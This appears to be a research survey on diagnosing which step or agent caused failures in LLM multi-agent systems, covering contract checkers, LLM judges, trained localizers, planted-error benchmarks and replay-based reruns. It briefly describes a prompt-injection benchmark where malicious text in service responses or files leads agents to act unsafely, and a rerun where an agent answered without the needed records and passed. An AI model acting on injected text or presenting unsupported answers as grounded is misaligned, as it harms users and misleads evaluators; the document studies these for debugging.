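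*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in the most detail. The system uses a language model to write global constraints from the tools' input and output formats and the policy document, if there is one. At each step, the model adds constraints based on the task and the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. In one retail run, an assistant fetched product details and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and compared the total with the assistant's claim.

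AgentRx uses ordinary code to check constraints on exact fields and a language model to check those that need interpretation. It logs each violation with its evidence. An LLM judge then reads the log with the trace and picks the first failure from which the run never recovered, though it may overrule the logged violations.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 hand-labeled failed runs, using GPT-5 throughout, and report that it improves step accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work. Comparing AgentRx with the same judge without the violation log is a better test of the contracts.

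| Failed runs | Judge alone | Judge with violation log |
|---|---|---|
| 39 retail tasks | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 42 cloud incidents | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| 44 web and file tasks | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| 45 runs from two earlier collections | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The log helped a lot in two groups and hardly at all in the other two. The retail tasks came with a written policy on which to base the constraints, while the cloud incidents and web tasks had none. Accuracy also depended on how the model wrote the constraints. When it wrote them all at once from the complete trace, accuracy on the 45 collected runs fell to 47.4%, below that of the judge alone. Even this cheaper version cost about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

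Some of AgentRx's errors show the drawback of not reasoning from conflicts. In one run, a coordinating agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around it. Much later, a safety filter blocked a request. The block was prominent in the log, and the judge blamed the filter. Under a contract that specifies how a component should behave given its input, a filter that correctly blocked what it received would not be at fault. But AgentRx attaches its constraints to steps, and it outputs a step and a failure category. It uses the classical idea of comparing expected with observed behavior, but doesn't compute which sets of components could be at fault.

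*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentScope, which relies more heavily on language models to do the checking. It first turns a trace into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then tests the graph against "neural invariants", conditions that include a question for a language model. One invariant checks whether a tool call matches the purpose stated in the previous step. AgentScope keeps every violation as a candidate, and a final model call chooses the one that best explains the bad outcome.

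The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the right step. The baselines are an LLM judge that reads the whole trace at once and one that reads it step by step. No method had access to the correct answer to the agent's task.

| Failed runs | Model | Judge, all at once | Judge, step by step | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 31.4% |
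| Who&When, generated systems | GPT-4o | 16.7% | 15.1% | 28.6% |
| Who&When, generated systems | GPT-5.1 | 21.4% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | GPT-4o | 5.2% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 24.1% | 22.4% |

The large gains are on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs that Bi and colleagues made by injecting errors into successful ones. They drew the errors from the same ten categories that AgentScope's invariants cover, so the test favors their method. On Who&When, the labeled runs from Zhang and colleagues, the advantage disappears with the newer model. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. That may be right, but then the Who&When results offer little support for the invariants.

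In classical terms, the ten categories are more like a list of known faults than a description of normal behavior. AgentScope therefore has the weakness of a strong fault model, because an error outside the list violates no invariant. AgentScope is closer to the classical method in keeping several candidates until the end, but it doesn't check which combinations of them are consistent with the evidence.

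### A checker that can leave the question open

An LLM judge nearly always returns a culprit, even when the trace doesn't contain enough evidence to identify one. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) proposes "diagnostic contracts" to prevent this. Each contract defines a violation and lists the records that can establish it. The verdict is "supported" if every run that could have produced those records contains the violation, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. Han proves that deleting records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it.

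The contracts cover four places where a team of agents can break down: routing information to the agent that needs it, deciding which evidence to admit, keeping shared state up to date, and turning a decision into an action. To create runs with known faults, Han froze runs just before one of these steps and continued each three times, with that step's mechanism unchanged, broken or restored. A deterministic checker confirmed the violation in all 288 broken runs and none of the 576 others. Han notes that this shows only that the checker follows its specification, because the checker reads logs that the test system wrote for it.

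A language model identified 26% of the broken mechanisms when given only the agents' public messages and final action, and 63% when given internal records, such as each agent's actual input and the decisions about evidence.

The model still gave unsupported verdicts when it had more records. Han gave it packages containing exactly the records that the checker uses, then removed the decisive ones. Under a generic prompt, the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of the 768 cases where the right answer was "unknown". A prompt that stated the contracts reduced this to 53 of 533, but the model returned a usable answer for only 78% of the packages, too few for Han's planned test to be conclusive. The improvement also didn't fully carry over to other software. When Han deleted irrelevant records, the model with the contracts kept its verdict in all 287 usable benchmark cases, but in only 13 of 28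 cases from an independently developed system, while the deterministic checker kept its verdict in all 28.

Han's contracts also revealed hidden faults in successful runs. In one run, a team had to choose between two answers. The evidence rule required counting copies of the same news story once, but the admission step counted two copies separately, which should have led the team to the wrong answer. The agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and answered correctly anyway. The final answer was still right in 43 of the 72 runs with a broken admission rule, so an engineer who investigated only failures would miss the fault in those runs.

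This is consistency reasoning applied to one mechanism at a time. "Supported" corresponds to a single-member conflict, such as {W} in the office assistant. From the outcome alone, the verdict would be "supported" for W and "unknown" for R, L and T. The classical method also records that at least one of those three is faulty, so the engineer knows where to look next.

### From violated assertions to repairs

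*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) uses contracts to choose what to fix. Its system, FlowFixer, works on agents built by connecting blocks, or nodes, on platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n. The connections are explicit, so FlowFixer can trace which component feeds which, as an engineer can with a circuit. A language model writes assertions for each node about what must be present, what must happen first, and how the output must relate to the input and the task. Code then checks the assertions against the failed run.

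In one case, a workflow planning a summer trip to Iceland suggested activities unsuitable for summer and left out hotels. The node that split the task into parts had neither kept the season nor included accommodation, though its assertions required both. FlowFixer traced the failure to that node's prompt and added the missing instructions.

FlowFixer gives each node a suspicion score rather than deriving minimal diagnoses. The score rises with the share of assertions the node violates and is higher for nodes earlier in the workflow, since early errors can cause later ones. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can't represent a finding such as {R, W}, where two separate repairs are necessary.

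On 443 failures, FlowFixer found the right node in 84.4% of cases, compared with 79.6% for DoVer, which tests possible diagnoses by changing and rerunning the agent. FlowFixer produced a working repair in 71.3% of cases, compared with 59.4% for the best competing repair system. Removing the symbolic representation lowered FlowFixer's accuracy at finding the node to 59.8%, so the contracts appear to matter. Removing its memory of past cases and earlier repair attempts lowered accuracy more, to 55.1%, so a good part of the result comes from experience with similar failures, which diagnosis from first principles was supposed to make unnecessary.

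### Hitting sets over statements in plain language

Other researchers do carry out the hitting-set step, but not to find faulty components in language model agents. Hipler and colleagues connect a runtime monitor to a diagnosis engine, which computes a set of minimal diagnoses when a requirement is violated while the system runs, and they tested this on circuits. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) uses a trained neural network to detect anomalies, then passes the resulting conflicts to a standard hitting-set solver. The hitting-set step works the same way whether the conflicts come from equations or from a trained model.

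*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents the closest match in natural language, a method called QXR for repairing collections of claims from different documents. Checking the claims in pairs isn't enough, because three claims can be jointly inconsistent even when any two are compatible. QXR uses a language model to check whether a set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the QuickXplain algorithm repeatedly splits the set and runs the check again until it isolates a minimal conflict. QXR then deletes a small hitting set (at least one claim from each conflict found so far) and repeats the process until the model finds no more contradictions.

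QXR was compared with asking the same model to pick out the largest consistent subset in one go, from sets of about 30 claims. When asked directly, models tended to discard too many claims. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly, and 96% with QXR. But Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR on another benchmark, where the contradictions were simpler.

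QXR uses more of the classical method than AgentRx, AgentScope or FlowFixer do. It finds minimal conflicts and removes at least one claim from each, although it looks for one small repair and doesn't list every minimal diagnosis. It also diagnoses claims rather than components, so deleting the claim that a customer lives at an old address doesn't show whether R or L introduced it. The procedure could diagnose components if the claims were "R kept its contract", "L kept its contract" and so on, with the trace held fixed as background. Each set of deleted claims would then be a diagnosis. He and colleagues can guarantee a correct repair only if the model judges consistency perfectly, and the same limit would apply here. If the model wrongly found a contradiction, the procedure would have to label a working component as faulty to remove it.

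## The case for inferring the source from recorded runs

Several of the contract-based systems end by giving a language model the trace and asking it to identify the source, so an engineer might reasonably skip the contracts. Most agents already log their runs, reading a log requires no formal description of any component, and one prompt works for agents built on any framework. Using the log alone also costs less than a third as much per run as AgentRx did with its constraints.

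A judge can also assess steps that nobody knows how to write a contract for. It would be hard to write a general rule for a fair reading of a film ranking, but a model that sees both the ranking and an agent's summary of it can detect that a film is missing. Like consistency-based diagnosis, this compares actual behavior with expected behavior, but the expectation comes from the judge's general sense of what a competent step looks like, not from a written component model. Statistical methods get their expectations from successful runs or from failures that people have labeled.

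### Who&When and the decisive step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues defined the standard version of the task and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Algorithm-generated systems produced 126 of the runs, and systems built by people produced the other 58.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, write the definition as follows. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, let the system continue from there, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The original action is a candidate error if

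Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

A run can contain several candidates, so the definition uses the earliest. The step where it occurs is the decisive step, and the agent that took that step is the responsible agent.

Suppose that in the office assistant, R returned an old address, L copied it, and T sent the file there. Correcting either R's answer or L's command would have sent the file to the right inbox. R's answer came first, so it is the decisive step, provided the log lists it as a separate step. The definition depends on what would happen in a rerun, which a method that only reads the log has to predict.

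Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a judge to find the mistake in a log. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log before answering. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops as soon as it reports a mistake. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

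Accuracy at finding the decisive step was close to that of random guessing. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on the 126 generated runs, the all-at-once method, without access to the task's correct answer, found 11.9% of the decisive steps, compared with 15.1% for picking a step at random.

### Following an error through the log

Scores have since risen a good deal. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, DeFA, with seven others on all 184 runs. The table shows six of the eight methods, all using the same model, GLM-5.2.

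| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Some of the improvement comes from better models, since even the original prompts now score above 14.2%. The rest comes from giving the model a procedure to follow. ErrorProbe, for example, works backward from the visible symptoms and has separate agents propose, investigate and verify explanations. The scores in the last column are high for every method, but the generated runs average only nine steps, so a guess near the middle of a run is within three steps of most other steps.

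Two other systems also split the reading of a run into steps. RAFFLES alternates between a judge that proposes a fault and evaluators that assess the proposal, so it doesn't accept a first impression without some criticism. SAFARI, by many of the same researchers, is designed for long traces and investigates them actively.

DeFA looks for the path by which an error reached the final answer. It first builds a graph of which steps used which earlier steps. Some links come from the agent framework's conventions, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model identifies the others by looking for steps that relied on something said earlier. DeFA splits a long log into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the rest. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from, and checks whether later steps repeated,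 amplified or corrected the problem. In a final call, the model picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. A web agent retrieved one list at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved list ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead. DeFA linked the three steps and named step 16 as the source because the error was introduced there, after the correct list had been retrieved.

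When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final call but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Long runs are still hard. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found only 17.2% of the decisive steps, although this was the best result of any method tested.

Stronger models may need less of this help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several commercial models directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the decisive steps in generated systems and 35.7% in hand-built ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 46.0% and 39.3%. The 3.6-point gap between the two models on hand-built systems is a difference of one run.

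### Training a small model to find the step

A team can train a small model on failures whose decisive step it already knows, instead of prompting a large model. Getting enough labels is difficult because experts take a long time to produce them. *AgenTracer* gets them by replaying failed runs with corrections and by using a program to inject faults into runs, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. According to the figures that Zhu and colleagues quote, the model finds 37.3% of the decisive steps in the generated part of Who&When and 20.7% in the hand-built part.

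StepFinder is much smaller and writes no text. An embedding model turns each step and the name of its agent into lists of numbers. A recurrent network then reads the sequence forward and backward, and an attention layer compares every step with every other, giving extra weight to steps by similar agents. The score for step t in a run of T steps is

score(t) = ℓ(t) + βΔ(t) + γb(t), where b(t) = −(t − 1)/(T − 1)

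Here ℓ(t) is the network's estimate that the step is faulty. Δ(t) measures how sharply the network's representation changes around that step, since an error often shows up as an abrupt change in the run. The last term falls from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last, which favors earlier steps when steps score similarly on the other terms. The weights β and γ set how much Δ(t) and the last term count.

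Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder on about 4,200 failures written by a language model, each with a known faulty step. It found 29.6% of the decisive steps in the generated systems and 23.0% in the hand-built ones, compared with 15.6% and 7.5% for GPT-4o at its best without access to the correct answer. On a short run, StepFinder took 0.6 seconds, the all-at-once judge took 2.9 seconds, and the step-by-step judge took 26 seconds. On long runs, StepFinder was barely faster than the all-at-once judge.

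A trained localizer's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of runs it was trained on. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrained StepFinder on part of TraceElephant, a collection of 218 naturally occurring failures from three agent systems, and tested it on the rest. StepFinder found 11.0% of the decisive steps, while Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model with no training on the task, found 23.9%.

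### Counting actions in failed and successful runs

Spectrum analysis comes from software debugging, where it ranks lines of code by how often they run in failing tests and in passing ones. FAMAS applies it to agents by repeating a task several times without changing anything and using the variation between runs to rank the agents' actions.

Suppose the office assistant handles the same request ten times and sends the file to the wrong address in four of them. A common formula from software debugging, called Ochiai, gives each action the score

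f / √(F × n)

where f is the number of failed runs containing the action, F is the total number of failed runs, and n is the number of runs of either kind containing it. (FAMAS need not use exactly this formula, but it shows how the ranking works.)

| Action | Failed runs (of 4) | Successful runs (of 6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the last invoice | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Send again after an error message | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
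| Look up the customer through R | 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Read earlier messages | 2 | 4 | 0.41 |

Opening the invoice ranks as the most suspicious step because it occurs in every failed run and only one successful run. The lookup is less suspicious because it occurs in every run. This ranking requires knowing which runs failed, but not a specification of what the assistant should do.

This ranking needs both successful and failed runs. If R's record is stale and R returns it every time, all ten runs fail, and every action that occurs in all of them scores 1. Many real tasks may also end the same way on every run. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It always succeeded on 77 and always failed on 28, so only 45 gave both outcomes. Counting also depends on how finely someone divides the actions. If "look up the customer"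 covers both good and bad lookups, the count doesn't distinguish them.

### Errors planted on purpose

The labels in Who&When are expert opinions about what would have saved a run. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by starting from runs that succeeded. It replays each run exactly up to a chosen step and introduces an error there. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), it does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt for that step, then letting the agent continue. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark includes a run only if the outcome changed from success to failure. The faulty step is therefore known by construction, except in the occasional run that might have failed by chance anyway.

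This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, some involving images or video. About half contain only text, and judges do much better on these than on the original benchmark. In a sample of 300 text runs, Deng and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 identified the exact step 69.7% of the time when given the whole log at once and 80.3% with DeFA.

Part of the reason is that the text runs are short, about six steps on average, and the planted error is often at the end. Duan and colleagues found that always choosing the last step is right 49.4% of the time. Their own system, RecordRoute, finds 90.9% of the planted errors without using a language model. It counts words, short phrases and fragments of words in each step, and learns from labeled runs which of these distinguish the faulty step from the others.

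RecordRoute scores each step without using the rest of the run, so it can't be checking whether the step's claims are true. Its accuracy was still 86.8% after Duan and colleagues replaced all the content words and numbers, leaving little more than function words and punctuation. On agent frameworks outside its training data, accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than always choosing the last step.

Xu and Gao found similar clues in two of the benchmark's agent systems. In ALFAgent, which plays text games, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, because the resumed steps contain none. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore locates the error 99.7% of the time. A simple word-count classifier applied to each step in isolation locates all 311 errors, mostly from common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

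Word counts work less well on natural failures, where nobody planted the error. RecordRoute did better than three older open models on two sets of natural failures, but on TraceElephant it found only 27.1% of the decisive steps, slightly more than Qwen2.5-14B. In AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a simpler word-count classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the planted errors but lost to it on the natural ones. The last two rows of the table give these results.

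| Failed runs | Origin of the error | Word counts, trained on labels | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 from ALFAgent | Planted | 100% | 58.8% (GPT-4.1) |
| 128 from Who&When Pro | Planted | 87.5% | 67.2% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| 108 from AFTraj | Planted | 65.7% | 48.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| 55 from AFTraj | Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% (GPT-4.1) |

Over AFTraj as a whole, GPT-4.1 and the word counts tie at 50.3%, but only because of how many planted and natural failures the dataset happens to include. All the coding failures are planted and most of the natural failures come from agentic tasks, so the type of task may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence of how well a trained localizer will do on a team's own failures.

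### Whether models know more than they report

Zheng and colleagues tested whether seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, fail at the task because they lack the information. They recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every step in a log, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those activations to separate the decisive step from the rest.

The probes beat the best of three prompting methods for every model on both parts of Who&When. In the generated systems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompting method, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

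They also tried to close it. A transformer contains many attention heads, which each draw information from particular parts of the text. Zheng and colleagues looked for "locator" heads, whose attention most often falls on the decisive step, and "writer" heads, which most directly influence the step number the model prints. Their method, grafting, takes a vote among up to five locator heads and adds the winning step to the signal from the writer heads. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the generated systems from 14.3% to 30.2%, and it beat the best prompt on exact steps in all 14 comparisons. However, grafting sometimes made the choice of agent worse. On the hand-built systems, Qwen named the right agent 32.1% of the time with grafting and 64.3% with the best prompt.

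The probes are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem because, unlike the prompted models, they were trained on labels. RecordRoute's word counts, also trained on labels, found 37.5% of the decisive steps in 126 Who&When runs, while the probes found between 36.5% and 47.6% in the generated systems. Much of what a probe detects in the activations could therefore be wording that tends to accompany an error, even if the model hasn't identified the error itself. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, although Zheng and colleagues used labels to choose the locator heads. For both methods, the internals of a 7-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to those of the much larger models that now get about half the generated runs right from a prompt.

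### Cause or accompaniment

Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the main objection to all these methods, which is that the methods can mistake something that accompanied a failure for its cause. In the runs behind the count table, for example, L may open the last invoice only when R returns no address. L would then open it in nearly every failed run, but stopping L from doing so would not fix the broken lookup.

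Judges can make the same mistake, partly because they are quick to report an error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* mixed ten successful runs in with 47 failed ones. Two judges built on GPT-6 models reported an error in eight of the ten, while one human annotator reported errors in none of them and another in one. The judges may have found real but harmless errors, but a judge could just as easily name a harmless error in a run that failed for another reason.

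Judges also tend to suspect the component that wrote most of the log. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested whether methods can tell a language model's errors from those introduced on the way from the model to the tool. An all-at-once judge blamed the model for 97 of 102 failures. The log doesn't show what each stage along that path received, so a command that changes in transit can look like one the model got wrong. For the office assistant, this mistake would mean retraining L when T had swapped the address.

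Defenders can reply that prompted judges, at least, do more than match surface patterns. Xu and Gao tested this by filling the empty steps after ALFAgent's planted errors with plausible reasoning about the task, so that the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. Four judges they had trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100% before the change and 31 to 99 points lower after it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were prompted without this training, lost 4 and 9 points. These two had located 361 errors correctly before the change, and they moved none of those answers to the step where the reasoning now ended.

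This shows that the prompted judges were not relying on that clue. But deleting the agent's reasoning lowered their scores by more than 40 points, leaving GPT-4.1 at about 15%. They seem to depend heavily on the agent's account of what it was doing, which is a problem if an agent doesn't write its reasoning down or writes something misleading.

Another reply is that the low scores are partly due to how the benchmarks are scored. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a run often has several plausible sources, and that accepting only one understates judges' accuracy. This may well explain some of the misses on Who&When, but it can't explain mistakes reported in successful runs.

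A diagnosis can also be useful before anyone has proved it. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's reports to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, agents were 6 to 15 points more accurate with these instructions than with ones based on Trace2Skill's own failure analysis. This improvement doesn't require DeFA to have identified the right step every time, since a good general description of what went wrong could also help.

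Finally, an engineer can treat the output as a list of candidates for the decisive step. StepFinder's top three choices include that step in 60% of runs from generated systems and 30% of runs from hand-built ones. At least in short runs, a lightweight analysis of the log can greatly reduce the number of steps worth changing and rerunning.

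## The case for changing one step and rerunning

An engineer can restore the agent to its state just before a step, make the correction, and let the agent continue to see how the run ends, rather than predicting the outcome. The engineer needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, but doesn't need a contract for any component or an opinion about which step looks wrong. If the correction works, the engineer has also tested a repair.

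In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard under which anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something earlier in the run should either test the claim by changing one step and rerunning, or use a method that such tests have validated.

### What finished runs cannot show

Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate the problem with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs for testing whether malicious text in an agent's surroundings leads it to act unsafely. Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in a response from an online service, and the rest came through local files, memory or tool descriptions. But the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify, so the high share of successes isn't good evidence that agents trust online services too much. After adjustment for the type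 of attack and of unsafe behavior, the odds ratio between services and local sources was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with services being more dangerous, less dangerous or no different.

Their alternative is to freeze a run at a chosen point, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. The frozen state includes files, databases, and the internal state of the running programs. The history that the agent sees is separate, so an experimenter can edit it without changing anything else. To test whether R's answer misdirected the customer's file, the experimenter would replace the old address in L's input with the current one and run L from there.

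Changing one step and rerunning can reveal causes that a log doesn't show. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

The edit has to be consistent with everything the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose the assistant had already overwritten the customer's record with the old address. Correcting only L's input would create a situation that could never arise in practice, where R gives the right answer but the record is wrong. The experimenter would have to restart from before the overwrite, or correct both the input and the record.

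### Replay step by step

A full test has five steps.

1. Record every request that the agent sends to a model or tool, and every response, in order.
2. Rebuild the run up to the chosen step.
3. Change one thing there.
4. Let the agent continue with live model and tool calls.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 4 without the change, and compare the outcomes over several continuations of each kind.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that carries out the first four. To rebuild a run, SymTrace restarts the agent's software from the same starting point. Whenever the software tries to call a model or tool, SymTrace checks that the request matches the recorded one in position and content, then returns the recorded response instead of making the call. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds a repair instruction to the request,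 and every call from then on is live. The agent reaches that step with the same history as in the failed run because all earlier responses come from the recording.

### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Another way to rebuild a run is to save a snapshot of its state and load it later, but the restored run can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in their other measurement, using AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tool calls can fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model could not cause any differences. They then saved snapshots of 24 states, restored them and compared what followed with the live runs. A hash, which acts as a fingerprint of the saved data, confirmed that the restored copies were identical to the originals. The restored runs still diverged from the live ones in 9 of the 24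 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

Restored runs diverged because they drew different pseudo-random numbers from the live run. The environment takes the next number from a stream to decide whether a tool call fails, but the snapshot didn't record the live run's position in the stream, so the restored runs started again from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, none of the 24 states diverged. Replaying the recorded steps from the start also worked, since it used up the same random numbers.

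Some natural checks would have missed this. Five restored copies of each state always matched, because all five restarted the stream at the same place. The final results also matched the live runs, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A model might react differently to a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test that. In a second environment, they copied saved database files back into place, but the program silently ignored them because it was still using a copy in memory.

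They therefore want every replay study to report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored, unedited runs agree with the original. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed reports one. SymTrace comes closer, since all 6,159 steps it rebuilt in one experiment matched the recorded versions, but that check covers only what SymTrace recorded.

Exact agreement may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of four comparable calls produced the same answer, while all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server processes together. Replay can still reproduce the recorded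 part of the run from stored responses, but the continuation will vary, so the experimenter has to compare success rates over many continuations. A suitable certificate would then show that restored and live runs behave alike on average, within a margin chosen in advance.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

The simplest way to test a repair is to apply it and run the whole task again. To examine how much this shows, Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks once on each of three agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each failed run where an error was both visible and fixable, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three agreed on the step in 74% of cases. The labeled failures form the SymFail dataset.

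Luan and colleagues first checked whether the same failure would happen again. It did in 67.97% of attempts when they restarted the task, and in 80.78% when SymTrace replayed the run up to the marked step. It happened in all three attempts for 41.42% of cases with restarts and 52.43% with replay. Replay doesn't reach 100% because the marked step itself runs live, and in 71% of cases there were only two or three earlier steps to reuse. Where SymTrace could reuse at least nine, its lead over restarting grew from 13 points to 26. (An LLM judge decided whether two failures were the same. In a check of 72 of its decisions, people overturned five.)

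They then compared ways of repairing the failures. Methods that restarted the task had up to three attempts, and methods that used replay had one.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Generic instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
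| Restart without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Specific instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

The most successful method, SymTrace, looks for symptoms such as repeated actions or an error that the agent ignored. When a step seems suspicious enough, it replays the run up to that step and adds an instruction describing the symptom. Restarting at random steps gave poor results, which shows that restarting from the middle is not enough on its own. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a good step from the benefit of telling the agent what went wrong there.

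The 6.90% may be lower than an ordinary retry would achieve. The restart prompts asked for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which could have discouraged the agents from gathering any. Luan and colleagues also logged only 254 API calls for what should have been more than 500 attempts with CrewAI, so either the log missed calls or many attempts did very little.

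Even a successful restart may not have fixed the original problem. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The failed run never obtained the weather records, and neither did the restart. The restarted agent gave an answer of 30%, said it was based on general knowledge of the city's weather, and the evaluator accepted it. Restarts can also turn success into failure. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

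A control solves this problem. Suppose the trace shows that R gave L the current address but L used an old one. The engineer suspects either a forgotten line in P about using the address on the last invoice or an earlier customer message that mentions the old address. The engineer restores the run to just before L writes the send command and has L write it 20 times under each of three conditions. These counts are invented.

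| Change to L's input | Commands with the right address (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 |
| Delete the invoice line from P | 7 |
| Delete the earlier message | 17 |

Deleting the line from P made almost no difference. Deleting the message raised the success rate from 30% to 85%. If the message had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in a thousand such experiments. Without the control, the engineer could easily have blamed P. Someone who deleted the line and reran up to three times, stopping at the first success, would see a success about 73% of the time, compared with 66% with no edit at all.

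The result shows that the message influences L. The fault could still be in L, for using an address from an old message, or in P, for not forbidding it, depending on what each component was supposed to do.

### What five methods change and hold fixed

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose what went wrong in a failed run, then edits the coordinating agent's plan or its instructions to another agent. *AgenTracer* corrects or spoils single actions to label its training data. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries up to three small edits to each step. Shah's Causal Agent Replay can change an action, a tool result, the history or the model, but its basic test has the same model make the same decision again. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to grade diagnoses. Each model under test reads a failed run and names one step and one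 replacement action.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What counts as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The coordinator's plan or message | Everything before a saved checkpoint | At least two of three continuations succeed |
| AgenTracer | One action | The task, though earlier steps may drift | The outcome flips |
| CausalFlow | One step, slightly edited | Earlier steps | Any of three edits succeeds once |
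| Causal Agent Replay | One decision, made again by the same model | Earlier actions | The success rate shifts by more than chance |
| ReplayRCA | One action, chosen by the model under test | Earlier actions, with every result checked | More successes than with the original action |

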